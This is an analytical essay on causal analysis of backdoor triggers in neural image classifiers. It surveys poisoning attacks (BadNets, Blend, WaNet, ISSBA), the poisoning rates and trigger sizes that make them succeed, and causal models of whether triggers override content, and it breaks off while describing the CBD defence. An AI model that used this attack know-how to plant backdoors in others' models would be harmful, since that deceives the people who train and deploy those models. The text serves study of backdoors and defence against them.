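# Causal Analysis of Backdoor Triggers in Neural Classifiers

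## Backdoor triggers and the vocabulary of causes

A backdoor in a neural classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the network. On ordinary inputs, the network works about as well as any other. But when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network outputs a label that the attacker chose in advance. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a turtle "turtle". If someone pastes a small coloured square into the corner of the picture, away from the animal, the classifier labels the picture "dog". It does the same to pictures of birds and horses with the square added. Here "dog" is the attacker's target label, and "turtle" is the picture's true label, meaning the correct label for the picture without the square.

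Most research on backdoors treats them as a security problem, since many developers train on data from strangers or download networks that someone else has trained. Causal analysis addresses a narrower question, which is what in the patched picture and the network produces the label "dog". *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the first methods for detecting backdoors, gives a popular answer, that triggers "override normal classification". On this account, the trigger adds an extra dimension to the space in which the network separates its classes, and any input that scores high on that dimension gets the target label "regardless of other features". The paper's example, a sticker that makes a network classify wolves, birds and dolphins as dogs, is nearly the same as the turtle case.

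This is a causal claim with two parts. The patch causes the label "dog", and the content features (shell, flippers, beak and everything else apart from the patch that bears on the true label) no longer determine the label, although they would without the patch. If the network reliably labels patched turtles as dogs, that is good evidence for the first part but fairly weak evidence for the second. The network might ignore the shell altogether, or it might still use the shell but give the patch more weight every time. In the second case, a fainter patch or a clearer turtle could change the label back to "turtle".

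### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker starts from a training set of labelled pictures and picks some of them, often at random, then adds the trigger to each, changes its label to the target label, and puts the altered pairs back among the rest. These altered pairs are the poisoned examples. The victim trains a network on the mixture in the ordinary way. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two terms:

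$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \Big( \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j) \Big)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, f its output, and L the loss, a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The first sum is over clean examples and the second is over poisoned ones. Training reduces both sums together, so the network has to learn to classify a turtle as a turtle and a turtle with a patch as a dog. The objective allows different ways of doing this. For example, the patch could stop the shell from affecting the output, or the shell could still affect it but less strongly than the patch does.

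Very little poison can be enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned photographs to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and got the target label on more than 90% of triggered inputs. More poison makes for a stronger backdoor, at some risk to ordinary performance. The share of poisoned examples may not be the attacker's most important choice, though: Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored networks to compare settings and found that the size of the trigger mattered more. (Some attackers leave the labels alone, in what researchers call clean-label attacks, and some use as a trigger a feature that already occurs in ordinary inputs, which makes the backdoor a semantic one.)

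Two numbers measure how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs it to match that of a network without a backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, from classes other than the target, that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class because, if the target is "dog", a patched dog labeled "dog" would count as a success even if the patch had no effect. In a balanced ten-class test set, patched dogs alone would give a network without a backdoor a success rate of about 10%.

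### Four attacks

Attacks differ chiefly in what they do to the picture, and four of them serve as standard test cases.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a patch as the trigger in *BadNets*. They put a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of handwritten digits, and a yellow square at the bottom of traffic signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored detector labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

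The Blend attack, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second image faintly over the whole picture. If x is the picture and k is the overlay (they tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise), the triggered input is αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets the overlay's strength. The attack's success rate rises with α, so an attacker can poison the training set with an overlay that nobody notices and use a stronger one at test time.

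The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is one fixed, smooth and barely visible warp of the whole image, with nothing added to the picture. During training, Nguyen and Tran also apply other, random warps to some images and keep the true labels, which they call "noise mode", so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor.

ISSBA makes a different trigger for every image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) train an encoder network to write a short text string into an image while changing its appearance as little as possible. The trigger is the faint noise pattern this leaves over the whole image.

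The first three attacks use sample-agnostic triggers, meaning that one patch, overlay or warp works on any input. ISSBA is meant to use sample-specific triggers, each made for one input and useless on others. Li and colleagues' formal definition is weaker, requiring only that different images carry different patterns. They tested whether a pattern made for one image fails on others by adding to each test image the pattern generated for a different image. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the triggers were largely specific to their images. On a set of celebrity faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, so the triggers were close to universal. They suspect the triggers generalize there because faces resemble one another so much.

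The target label can vary too. In what Gu and colleagues call the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network label each digit as the next one up, so a patched 3 is labeled 4 and a patched 7 is labeled 8. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits. It could hardly have done so without identifying the original digit, so "regardless of other features" cannot be true of every backdoor. At best, the phrase describes attacks with a single target label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) covers both kinds of attack by describing the backdoor as a second task that the same network has learned, and the trigger as what switches the network from the main task to the second. Switching tasks is not quite the same as overriding the content features, because the network may still extract them as well as before and use them differently.

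Gu and colleagues sketch an idealized design in which the difference would be easy to see. One network classifies the image, a separate network detects the trigger, and a final layer passes on the classifier's answer unless the detector has fired. If the detector fired, the classifier would still compute "turtle" in full, and the final layer would then discard it. But the attacker usually cannot add parts to the victim's network, so poisoning has to produce weights that imitate this design within the existing network. Those weights need not keep classification and trigger detection separate.

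### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows between them. The graph for the trained classifier has one arrow from the patch to the output and another from the content features to the output. Arrows matter because two variables can be correlated even when neither affects the other, for example when they share a common cause, called a confounder.

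Even before an attacker alters the turtle pictures, sand can predict turtles without causing them. Suppose a photographer took half of the pictures on beaches and half in parks. On the beaches, 80% of the pictures show a turtle and 90% show sand; in the parks, 10% show a turtle and 10% show sand. Within each place, sand and turtles are independent. Across the whole collection, 73% of the pictures with sand contain a turtle, against 17% of those without. But putting sand under an animal doesn't change which animal it is. The place is the confounder, with one arrow to the sand and another to the animal.

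An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The notation is do(·). *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021), a paper on image recognition, treats the operation as surgery on the graph, which cuts the arrow from the confounder C into the variable X and leaves the rest intact. If C is the only confounder, the effect of X on Y follows from ordinary observations:

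$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, C = c)\,P(C = c)$$

For the photographs, the probability of a turtle after someone puts sand in the picture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. It is also 45% after someone removes the sand, so the gap between 73% and 17% came entirely from the place.

Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs the field follows, called the route from sand back to place and on to animal a "back-door path". *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) defines this as any path between two variables that starts with an arrow pointing into the first. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that such paths allow a non-causal flow of information between the variables. Back-door paths are unrelated to backdoor attacks and exist even in data that no attacker has altered. Because this subject involves both meanings, "confounding path" is the safer name.

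An experimenter with a trained network seldom needs the formula, because she can intervene directly by pasting in the patch, running the network, and reading off the label. She decides which pictures get the patch, so no common cause links the patch to the content. Attack success rate, measured this way, estimates P(dog | do(patch)) over pictures of other animals.

A test of a backdoor trigger needs controls. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the success rate "with a wrong key", which should be 0%. If any pair of glasses produced the target label, not just the pair from the training set, the particular trigger would not matter.

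Another control is to test the same trigger on a network trained without poisoned data. Gu and colleagues did so in a version of the traffic-sign attack where the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong label rather than a particular one. The unpoisoned detector's accuracy dropped from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square, while the backdoored detector's dropped from 86.4% to 1.3%. So the square lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, perhaps because it hides part of the sign or looks unfamiliar, and the poisoned training accounts for the rest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition of a pixel-pattern backdoor excludes this side effect by assuming that an unpoisoned network gives the same correct label with or without the trigger. That idealization is reasonable for one pixel in a corner but less so for a sticker on a sign.

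A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a network classified a patched picture of a turtle as "dog", how would it have classified the same picture without the patch? A classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who kept the original picture can run the classifier on it and find out. A defender who has only the patched copy must guess what the patch covered. The guess is harder with WaNet, which moves pixels all over the picture by warping it instead of adding a patch.

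Sample-specific triggers, such as ISSBA's, add a further difficulty because the picture's content helps determine the pattern. The graph therefore needs an arrow from content to trigger, and the two no longer vary independently. Suppose an experimenter swaps the turtle for a horse but keeps the turtle's pattern, and the classifier outputs "horse". The 23.3% success rate with swapped patterns on ImageNet suggests that the pattern never worked as a trigger for the horse picture, rather than that the horse's features overrode it.

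Li and colleagues also tested their attack on 1,000 images of pure random noise. When they added ISSBA triggers made for those images, the ImageNet classifier assigned the target label to 100% of them and the face classifier to 99.9%. The trigger evidently works without content features. It also overrides them almost every time when they are present, as the ordinary success rate of 99.5% shows. It is harder to tell whether content has any effect on the label when the trigger is present, because the success rates with and without content are both so close to 100% that a modest effect would barely show.

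### What caused the labels, and what causes the output

The literature often conflates two causal questions about the patch. The first is why a patched turtle in the training set has the label "dog". The attacker gave it that label and also added the patch, so the patch and the label share a common cause, much as sand and turtles did on the beach. The patch did not cause the label, and the attacker could have written "dog" without adding the patch.

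The other question is why the trained network outputs "dog" for this picture. The patch can be a cause of that output, because adding it changes the label and removing it changes the label back. The patch and the label were correlated in the training data, and training produced weights that make the output depend on the patch.

Knowing how the training data was made does not always settle what the trained network responds to, and WaNet is the clearest case. When Nguyen and Tran trained networks without the noise mode, clean accuracy and attack success were about as high as with it, so by those two measures the networks had learned the warp. But when they searched for the smallest change that would push any image into the target class, they found a few scattered points. The networks had learned to respond to pixel-level artefacts that the warping left behind, rather than to the warp itself,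 which the attacker had used to label the images.

In the noise mode, randomly warped images kept their true labels, so the network could no longer predict the target label from the artefacts alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network gave the target label to 99.55% of images with the chosen warp and the true label to 93.55% of images with other warps, close to its 94.15% accuracy on clean images. ISSBA on faces shows a similar mismatch between design and result. The attacker made a separate pattern for each face, but the network evidently responded to something the patterns had in common.

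Poisoning can also fail to produce any such mechanism. When Nguyen and Tran made the warp too slight, the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held steady. They attribute the fall to the network treating the attacker's labels as ordinary labelling mistakes, because the poisoned pictures were a small minority and looked almost the same as clean ones.

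## What it would mean for a trigger to override an input's true features

To find out whether a trigger overrides the content features or merely outweighs them, an experimenter has to change the content and keep the trigger the same.

### Four predictions

The smallest useful experiment uses four images. Suppose a backdoored classifier has the target label "ship". An experimenter runs it on a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, each without the trigger and then with it. This two-by-two design varies the content of the image and the presence of the trigger.

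| What the trigger does | Cat, no trigger | Dog, no trigger | Cat with trigger | Dog with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the content | cat | dog | ship | ship |
| Contributes strongly | cat | dog | ship | dog |
| Acts jointly with the content | cat | dog | dog | ship |

A trigger overrides an input's true features if the network's label depends on the animal when the trigger is absent but is "ship" for every animal when the trigger is present. The pictures without the trigger are necessary because a broken network that labels everything "ship" would give the same answers on the two pictures with the trigger.

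A trigger that only contributes strongly can change the label of the cat image but not the dog image, perhaps because the dog fills the frame and the cat is half hidden behind a sofa. In the joint pattern, the trigger changes both labels, but the new label depends on the animal. Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack, which gives each digit the next one's label, works this way.

Four labels can still mislead. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests its defence against a backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from one class. If that class is cats, the patched cat gets "ship" and the patched dog gets "dog", which is also the pattern of a strong contribution. Yet this trigger acts jointly with the content, because "ship" requires both the patch and a cat. Adding the patch to blurry dogs would distinguish the two cases. A trigger that makes a strong contribution but fails to change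 the label of a clear dog should change the label of a blurry one, whereas a cats-only trigger should leave the label as "dog" for as long as the network can still recognize a dog.

The override pattern is open to a similar doubt. A trigger that only contributes strongly will produce "ship" twice if neither animal is clear enough to beat it. So override has to be a claim about a whole range of contents. Write f(c, t) for the label the network gives to content c, with t = 1 if the trigger is present and t = 0 if it is absent. The trigger overrides the contents in a set C if

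$$f(c, 1) = \text{ship for every } c \text{ in } C, \quad \text{while } f(c, 0) \text{ varies with } c.$$

If a thousand patched photographs all get the label "ship", that is good evidence that the trigger overrides the true features of similar photographs. Wang and colleagues' phrase "regardless of other features" puts no limit on C, so no finite set of tests can establish their claim.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) make a weaker claim in *BBCaL*, a paper on detecting triggered inputs. Their causal graph for a triggered picture keeps the arrow from image to prediction but draws it as a faint dotted line, and they write that this path "plays a minor role". Taken literally, this means the trigger contributes strongly to the prediction, but a clear enough picture of a cat could still be classified as a cat.

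### Choosing the altered picture

Running the experiment takes little compute, because a trained network is deterministic and each counterfactual requires one more forward pass, but it is hard to decide which altered picture to run.

The phrase "without the trigger" is ambiguous, because something has to fill the corner where the patch was. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, formally define what makes one particular event the cause of another, and they extend the definition to contrasts such as "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall". Similarly, if a grey square in the corner also produces the label "ship", the patch rather than the original pixels may have caused that label, but the patch rather than the grey square did not. Attack success rate compares the patch with the original pixels. A defender who doesn't have the original picture may have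 to compare the patch with a substitute such as the grey square.

Changing the content raises a different problem, keeping the trigger the same. A patch can go into the same corner of another photograph, though it may cover grass in one and an ear in the other. The Blend attack's overlay is also easy to reuse. With WaNet, the experimenter can apply the same warp to another photograph, but it will move different pixels and leave different traces. ISSBA's patterns depend on the picture, so the experimenter can only ensure that each picture has a valid trigger.

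### An additive trigger and a gated one

Two toy classifiers show why the override pattern alone cannot settle the question. Each computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In both classifiers, the content of the cat photograph gives "cat" a score of 6, "dog" 2 and "ship" 1, so without the trigger both answer "cat" with a probability of 0.98.

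In the additive classifier, the trigger adds 9 to the score for "ship" and leaves everything else alone. In the gated classifier, the trigger also switches off the content scores. If c_k is the content's score for label k, and the square bracket equals 1 for "ship" and 0 for any other label, the final scores are:

$$\text{additive: } s_k = c_k + 9t\,[k = \text{ship}]$$

$$\text{gated: } s_k = (1 - t)\,c_k + 9t\,[k = \text{ship}]$$

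When t = 0 the two formulas are identical, so the classifiers agree on every ordinary input and have the same clean accuracy. When the trigger is present, the additive classifier scores "ship" at 10 and "cat" at 6, so it predicts "ship" with a probability of about 0.98. The gated classifier scores "ship" at 9 and every other class at 0, so its probability for "ship" is above 0.999. Both classifiers also predict "ship" for a dog photograph with similar scores when the trigger is present, so both show the override pattern.

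Attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either. With the additive trigger, the classifier outputs "ship" whenever the highest content score exceeds the content score for "ship" by less than 9. If that gap is below 9 for every picture in the test set, both classifiers have an attack success rate of 100%.

They differ when the experimenter makes the cat clearer. The table shows the probability of "ship" with the trigger present as the content's score for "cat" rises and the other scores stay the same.

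| Content's score for "cat" | Additive: probability of "ship" | Gated: probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.9998 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.9998 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.9998 |

At a cat score of 12, the additive classifier answers "cat" despite the trigger. No cat score, however high, changes the gated classifier's answer. An experimenter who can read the probabilities may be able to tell the two apart at a lower score, because at 8 the additive classifier still answers "ship" but its probability for that label has already fallen to 0.88. The ranking of the other classes also distinguishes them. The additive classifier puts "cat" second, well ahead of "dog", while the gated one gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability.

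Making the cat fainter is much less useful because it weakens the evidence for "cat", so both classifiers still output "ship". Removing the content altogether has the same problem, so a test on random noise, like Li and colleagues', could not distinguish the two classifiers.

In practice, the informative end of the table may be hard to reach, because perhaps no photograph of a cat scores above 9. An experimenter could adjust the pixels until the cat score rises, but this might spoil the trigger, or produce a picture so unlike a photograph that the network's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats photographs. If the clearest real cat scores 9, the additive trigger does override the content of every real photograph, by the definition above. But it does so only because 9 is less than 10. The content still has its full effect on the scores, so a defender who could subtract the trigger's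 9 points would get "cat" back. In the gated classifier, the final scores contain nothing to recover, although earlier layers might.

A real network could also lie anywhere between the two. Suppose the trigger multiplies the content scores by 0.1 instead of 0. "Ship" then gets 9.1, and the cat would need a score above 91 to win. Content can still override this trigger in principle, but no experimenter will see it happen. It therefore makes sense to measure both the range of contents over which the label holds and how much of the content's effect on the scores survives. In Gu and colleagues' idealized design, which has a separate trigger detector, none of that effect survives.

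### Pre-emption

The gated trigger resembles a well-known puzzle about causes, which Halpern (2015) retells in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later.

Lawyers and many philosophers use a but-for test to identify causes. Under this test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails here because the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, even though her throw plainly shattered it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts and thereby stops another from acting. It has been a serious problem for counterfactual theories of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*,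 David Lewis proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory because of doubts about how it handled pre-emption.

Halpern and Pearl represent the story with equations. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

The important arrow runs from Suzy's hit to Billy's and is inhibitory, meaning that her hit prevents his. The gated classifier has the same kind of arrow, from the trigger to the content scores, but the additive classifier does not. In the gated classifier, the cat's features are in the picture and would have determined the label without the trigger, but the trigger stops them from affecting the output.

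The analogy is imperfect for a patched cat because Billy's rock would have produced the same result as Suzy's, whereas the cat's features would have produced a different label. Without the patch, the label would be "cat" instead of "ship", so the but-for test correctly identifies the patch as a cause. Halpern proves that any but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition that he and Pearl have proposed since 2001. The trigger is therefore a cause of "ship" in both toy classifiers, and only the content's role is in dispute.

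Full pre-emption requires a picture of a real ship with the patch added. The classifier still outputs "ship" if the experimenter removes the patch, or if she keeps the patch and replaces the ship with a cat, so neither the patch nor the ship passes the but-for test. Attack success rate excludes these pictures, even though they show most clearly how the two classifiers differ in what caused the label.

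Halpern's 2015 definition handles such cases by letting an investigator freeze some variables at the values they actually had while changing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator freezes that fact and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If the investigator removes Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whichever actual values are frozen, so his throw was not a cause.

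The same procedure works on the gated classifier with the patched ship, where the content scores were switched off. If we hold those scores at zero and remove the trigger, all three labels tie at zero, so nothing favours "ship". This shows that the trigger, not the hull, was a cause of the label.

The additive classifier resembles another of Halpern's examples, a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned down the forest. Neither blocked the other. The 2015 definition makes the lightning and the match together the cause and each of them only a part of it, while the two earlier versions call each one a cause. If the hull contributes 6 points to "ship" and the trigger 9, either is enough to win alone, and they cause the label together. (In a variant of the fire, the forest burns only if both the lightning and the match are present. That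 is the structure of a trigger that works only on cats, and there the but-for test counts both as causes.)

Halpern and Pearl argue that showing that one cause acted rather than another requires a variable whose value differs between the two cases. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. The picture and the label of the patched ship don't provide such a variable, because both classifiers answer "ship" whichever of the two causes is removed. The content score after the trigger has acted does differ, but testers have to look at hidden neurons to find it in a real network.

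Halpern and Pearl also define a stricter notion, the strong cause, which forces its effect whatever values the other variables take. This comes close to override, because if the picture's content is among those variables, a trigger that strongly causes the label "ship" overrides the content.

They think this notion is usually too strict, and their reason applies to triggers. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would burn down the forest. Each match is a strong cause of the fire. But if we allow that an arsonist might feel guilty and call the fire department, which would save the forest whatever the other one did, neither match alone is a strong cause any more, even though nobody called and the fire burned exactly as before. Likewise, the additive trigger strongly causes "ship" if no cat can score above 9, but not if the experimenter allows for a cat that scores 12. Whether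 a trigger overrides the content therefore depends partly on which contents she counts as possible.

### How training could produce a dominant trigger

Neither toy classifier explains where the 9 points or the gate would come from. Guo and colleagues (*SCALE-UP*) and Hu and colleagues both address this by modeling training as kernel regression, a simplification they use to justify their detection methods.

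In this model, the classifier keeps all its training examples and compares each new picture with every one of them. A function K, called the kernel, measures similarity:

$$K(x, x_i) = e^{-2\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

The double bars give the distance between the two pictures, pixel by pixel, and γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. Each class's score is its share of the new picture's total similarity to the training examples. Poisoned examples count towards the target label because that is the label they have in the training set:

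$$\text{score for ship} = \frac{\sum_{\text{clean ships}} K + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} K}{\sum_{\text{all clean}} K + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} K}$$

Suppose the training set has ten classes of 100 clean images each, plus 100 poisoned images with the label "ship". The new picture is a cat with the trigger. Let its similarity be 0.1 to each clean cat, 0.02 to every other clean image, and 0.5 to each poisoned image, which has the same trigger. The totals are:

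- clean cats: 100 × 0.1 = 10
- each of the other nine clean classes, including ships: 100 × 0.02 = 2
- poisoned images: 100 × 0.5 = 50

The total is 10 + 18 + 50 = 78. "Ship" gets 52/78, or 67%, and "cat" gets 10/78, or 13%. The cat's features still affect the result, since clean cats contribute five times as much as clean dogs. The poisoned images contribute more because they all share the same trigger and label, while cats vary in colour, pose and background. Without the trigger, the same cat would have little similarity to the poisoned images. If that similarity is negligible, "cat" wins with 10/28 against 2/28 for each other class, and clean accuracy does not suffer.

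If only 10 images are poisoned, they contribute 5 instead of 50. "Ship" now gets 7/33 and "cat" 10/33, so the attack fails. The two labels tie at 16 poisoned images, and with 17 the attack works. So in this model the trigger's dominance depends on the number of poisoned examples and how closely a triggered picture resembles them.

With the similarities fixed at these values, the trigger looks additive. With 100 poisoned images, "cat" would win if the picture's similarity to clean cats rose from 0.1 to above 0.52. But the similarities depend on one another, and for a patch, the kernel links them in a way that looks more like a gate.

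*SCALE-UP*'s proof relies on the trigger reducing a picture's similarity to clean examples but not to poisoned ones. Let a be the similarity between two pictures' pixels outside the patch. A triggered picture and a poisoned example have identical pixels inside the patch, so their overall similarity is a. A triggered picture and a clean example also differ inside the patch, and because the kernel turns added distances into multiplied similarities, their overall similarity is a × g, where g is between 0 and 1. Each clean example has its own g, which is smaller the more the patch contrasts with that example's ordinary corner.

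Suppose now that 10 of the 100 poisoned images were originally typical cats, and that g is 0.05 for all clean images. If, outside the patch, the new picture has an average similarity of a to the cats, the 100 clean cats contribute 100 × 0.05 × a, or 5a, to "cat", and the 10 poisoned cats contribute 10a to "ship". A clearer cat raises a, but this increases both totals in the same proportion, so "ship" still wins. Only an unusual picture could still be classified as a cat, for example one almost identical to a particular clean cat in the training set.

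If g is 0.2 instead, the clean cats contribute 20a, against 10a from the poisoned cats plus whatever the poisoned dogs, birds and others add, so a clear enough cat can still be classified as a cat. With these numbers the dividing line is at g = 0.1. Whether content can override the trigger in kernel regression therefore depends on how much the patch stands out and how many poisoned examples come from each class.

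### Measured poisoning rates and the limits of the kernel model

The theorem in *SCALE-UP* assumes a far higher poisoning rate than attackers normally use. Guo and colleagues prove that as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, a poisoning rate of nearly 50%, a triggered image keeps the target label even after a defender multiplies all its pixel values. In their experiments, they poisoned 5–10% of the training set, and at least 97% of triggered inputs got the target label. Hu and colleagues poisoned 10% by default and report success rates of at least 92% for nine attacks on each of three datasets.

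These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that its condition is sufficient for the attack to work. Its proof shows that the target label gets at least half of the total similarity, but the classifier picks whichever label has the largest share. In the example above, "ship" needs 48 poisoned images to reach half but only 17 to have the largest share.

Lower poisoning rates are a harder test. The version of the example that failed had 10 poisoned images in 1,010, or about 1%. Abad and colleagues tested rates between 0.5% and 2% on four standard networks pretrained on another dataset. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack on one of these networks, ResNet, succeeded about 40% of the time when the trigger was a black square with sides 6% of the image's width and height. Enlarging the sides to 8% raised the success rate above 90%. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition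 attack succeeded with a poisoning rate below 0.01%.

The kernel model can explain part of this. A larger square differs from ordinary corners at more pixels, which lowers g and reduces every clean example's influence on how the picture is classified. Contrast with the background should help for the same reason. Consistent with this, Abad and colleagues found that black squares rarely worked in the corners of handwritten digit images, where the background is already black, while white squares did.

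A formula that compares pixels with a fixed kernel does not easily explain the differences between networks, because it predicts the same result for any network given the same training pictures, however many layers are free to change. AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks, resisted most of the attacks that succeeded on the others. When Abad and colleagues froze its feature-extracting layers and retrained only the last layer, the attack's success rate was close to zero. The backdoor began to work when they retrained the whole final block of layers. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, plays some part, but are unsure.

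There is also a gap between the formula and the mathematics behind it. Both papers appeal to research on the neural tangent kernel, which shows that, under certain conditions, an infinitely wide network trained for long enough behaves like a kernel method. The result that Hu and colleagues quote has the form

$$f(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where X is the set of training pictures, Y their labels, and Θ the kernel. The middle factor, an inverse matrix, corrects for how similar the training examples are to one another. The share formula leaves it out, and it also replaces Θ, which depends on the network's design, with the simple pixel kernel K.

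The omission matters most when few training examples are poisoned. For one of the 10 poisoned cats in the training set, the share formula uses a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other nine poisoned images, so "ship" gets 1 + 4.5 + 2 = 7.5 and "cat" gets 10. The formula therefore predicts "cat", although the picture's training label was "ship". The full expression would predict "ship", because the inverse matrix makes it reproduce every training label exactly, however few examples are poisoned. This doesn't guarantee that a new triggered picture will get the target label. The share formula still understates how closely training can fit a small minority of examples, and poisoned examples are usually a small minority.

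Finally, real networks have finite width and learn features as they train, so which pictures count as similar changes during training. The model leaves out this change and the order in which a network learns things. WaNet suggests that this is a large omission. Its warp is barely visible, so a warped cat should be nearly as close to the clean cats in pixel distance as the unwarped one, and the share formula would probably label it "cat". But Nguyen and Tran's network almost always gave such pictures the target label. Training must have led it to compare pictures by a measure other than pixel distance, one that gives a slight warp more weight than the cat itself.

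## The attacker as a common cause of image and label

Kernel regression predicts what a classifier will learn from a poisoned training set. Several defences instead use a causal graph to model how the attacker made the set, and derive from it a way to train a classifier on the same data without it learning the backdoor.

### The graph and the adjustment formula

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, drew the causal graph that later papers borrow. Its variables are the image X, its label Y, and the attack B, which is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. An arrow runs from X to Y because what an image shows normally determines its label. Arrows also run from B to both X and Y because the attacker adds the trigger to the image and changes the label. B therefore confounds X and Y through the path X ← B → Y. The attacker plays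 the same role here as the place did in the photographs of turtles and sand.

The usual remedy is the adjustment formula, this time with the attack as the confounder:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B)\,P(B)$$

It helps to put it next to the quantity that ordinary training estimates:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

The two differ only in the final weight. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 10% of the training set. If a picture of a turtle has the patch, B must be 1, because only the attacker adds patches, so ordinary training puts all the weight on the attacker's label, "dog". The adjustment formula gives "dog" a weight of only 10% and gives the other 90% to the label the same picture would have as a clean example. If that label is "turtle", the adjusted classifier outputs "turtle".

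Zhang and colleagues don't apply the formula, because it requires the value of B for every training example and they consider B "hardly detectable and measurable". (A defender who knew B could delete the poisoned examples.) Instead, they try to train a network whose internal representation of an image contains no trace of the attack, a method they call Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD).

### CBD: two networks, one to absorb the trigger

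CBD trains two networks on the same poisoned data. The first is supposed to learn the trigger and as little else as possible, so Zhang and colleagues train it for only about five epochs (passes through the training set) and then freeze its weights.

They stop so soon because networks learn triggers early. For BadNets, Blend, WaNet and a patch attack called Trojan, Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss on CIFAR-10 separately for clean and poisoned examples. The loss on the poisoned examples fell to almost zero within several epochs, while the network was still learning the clean ones. This is expected when all the poisoned examples share one trigger.

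The second network is the one the defender will use. It trains for 100 epochs on an objective with three terms:

$$\min \; \beta\, I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R)$$

Z is the second network's embedding of a picture, the list of 64 numbers from which its last layer computes a label, and R is the first network's embedding. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalizes needless detail about the picture in Z, and β sets how strongly. The second favors embeddings that predict the label. The third penalizes information that Z shares with R, which should mostly encode the trigger.

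Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so Zhang and colleagues replace each term with one that is easier to compute. The first becomes a penalty on large values in Z. For the third, they train a small extra network to distinguish genuine pairs, where Z and R come from the same image, from shuffled pairs. The second network learns to produce embeddings that make the two kinds of pair hard to tell apart, which requires Z to contain little information about R.

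The remaining term becomes an ordinary classification loss in which each example has a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x) + L_C(x)}$$

L_B and L_C are the losses of the first and second networks on that example. A patched turtle image labeled "dog" might have a loss of 0.01 on the first network, which has learned the patch, and 2 on the second. Its weight is then 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A clean turtle image with a loss of 1 on both networks gets a weight of 0.5, a hundred times as much. The poisoned example therefore has little effect on the second network's training.

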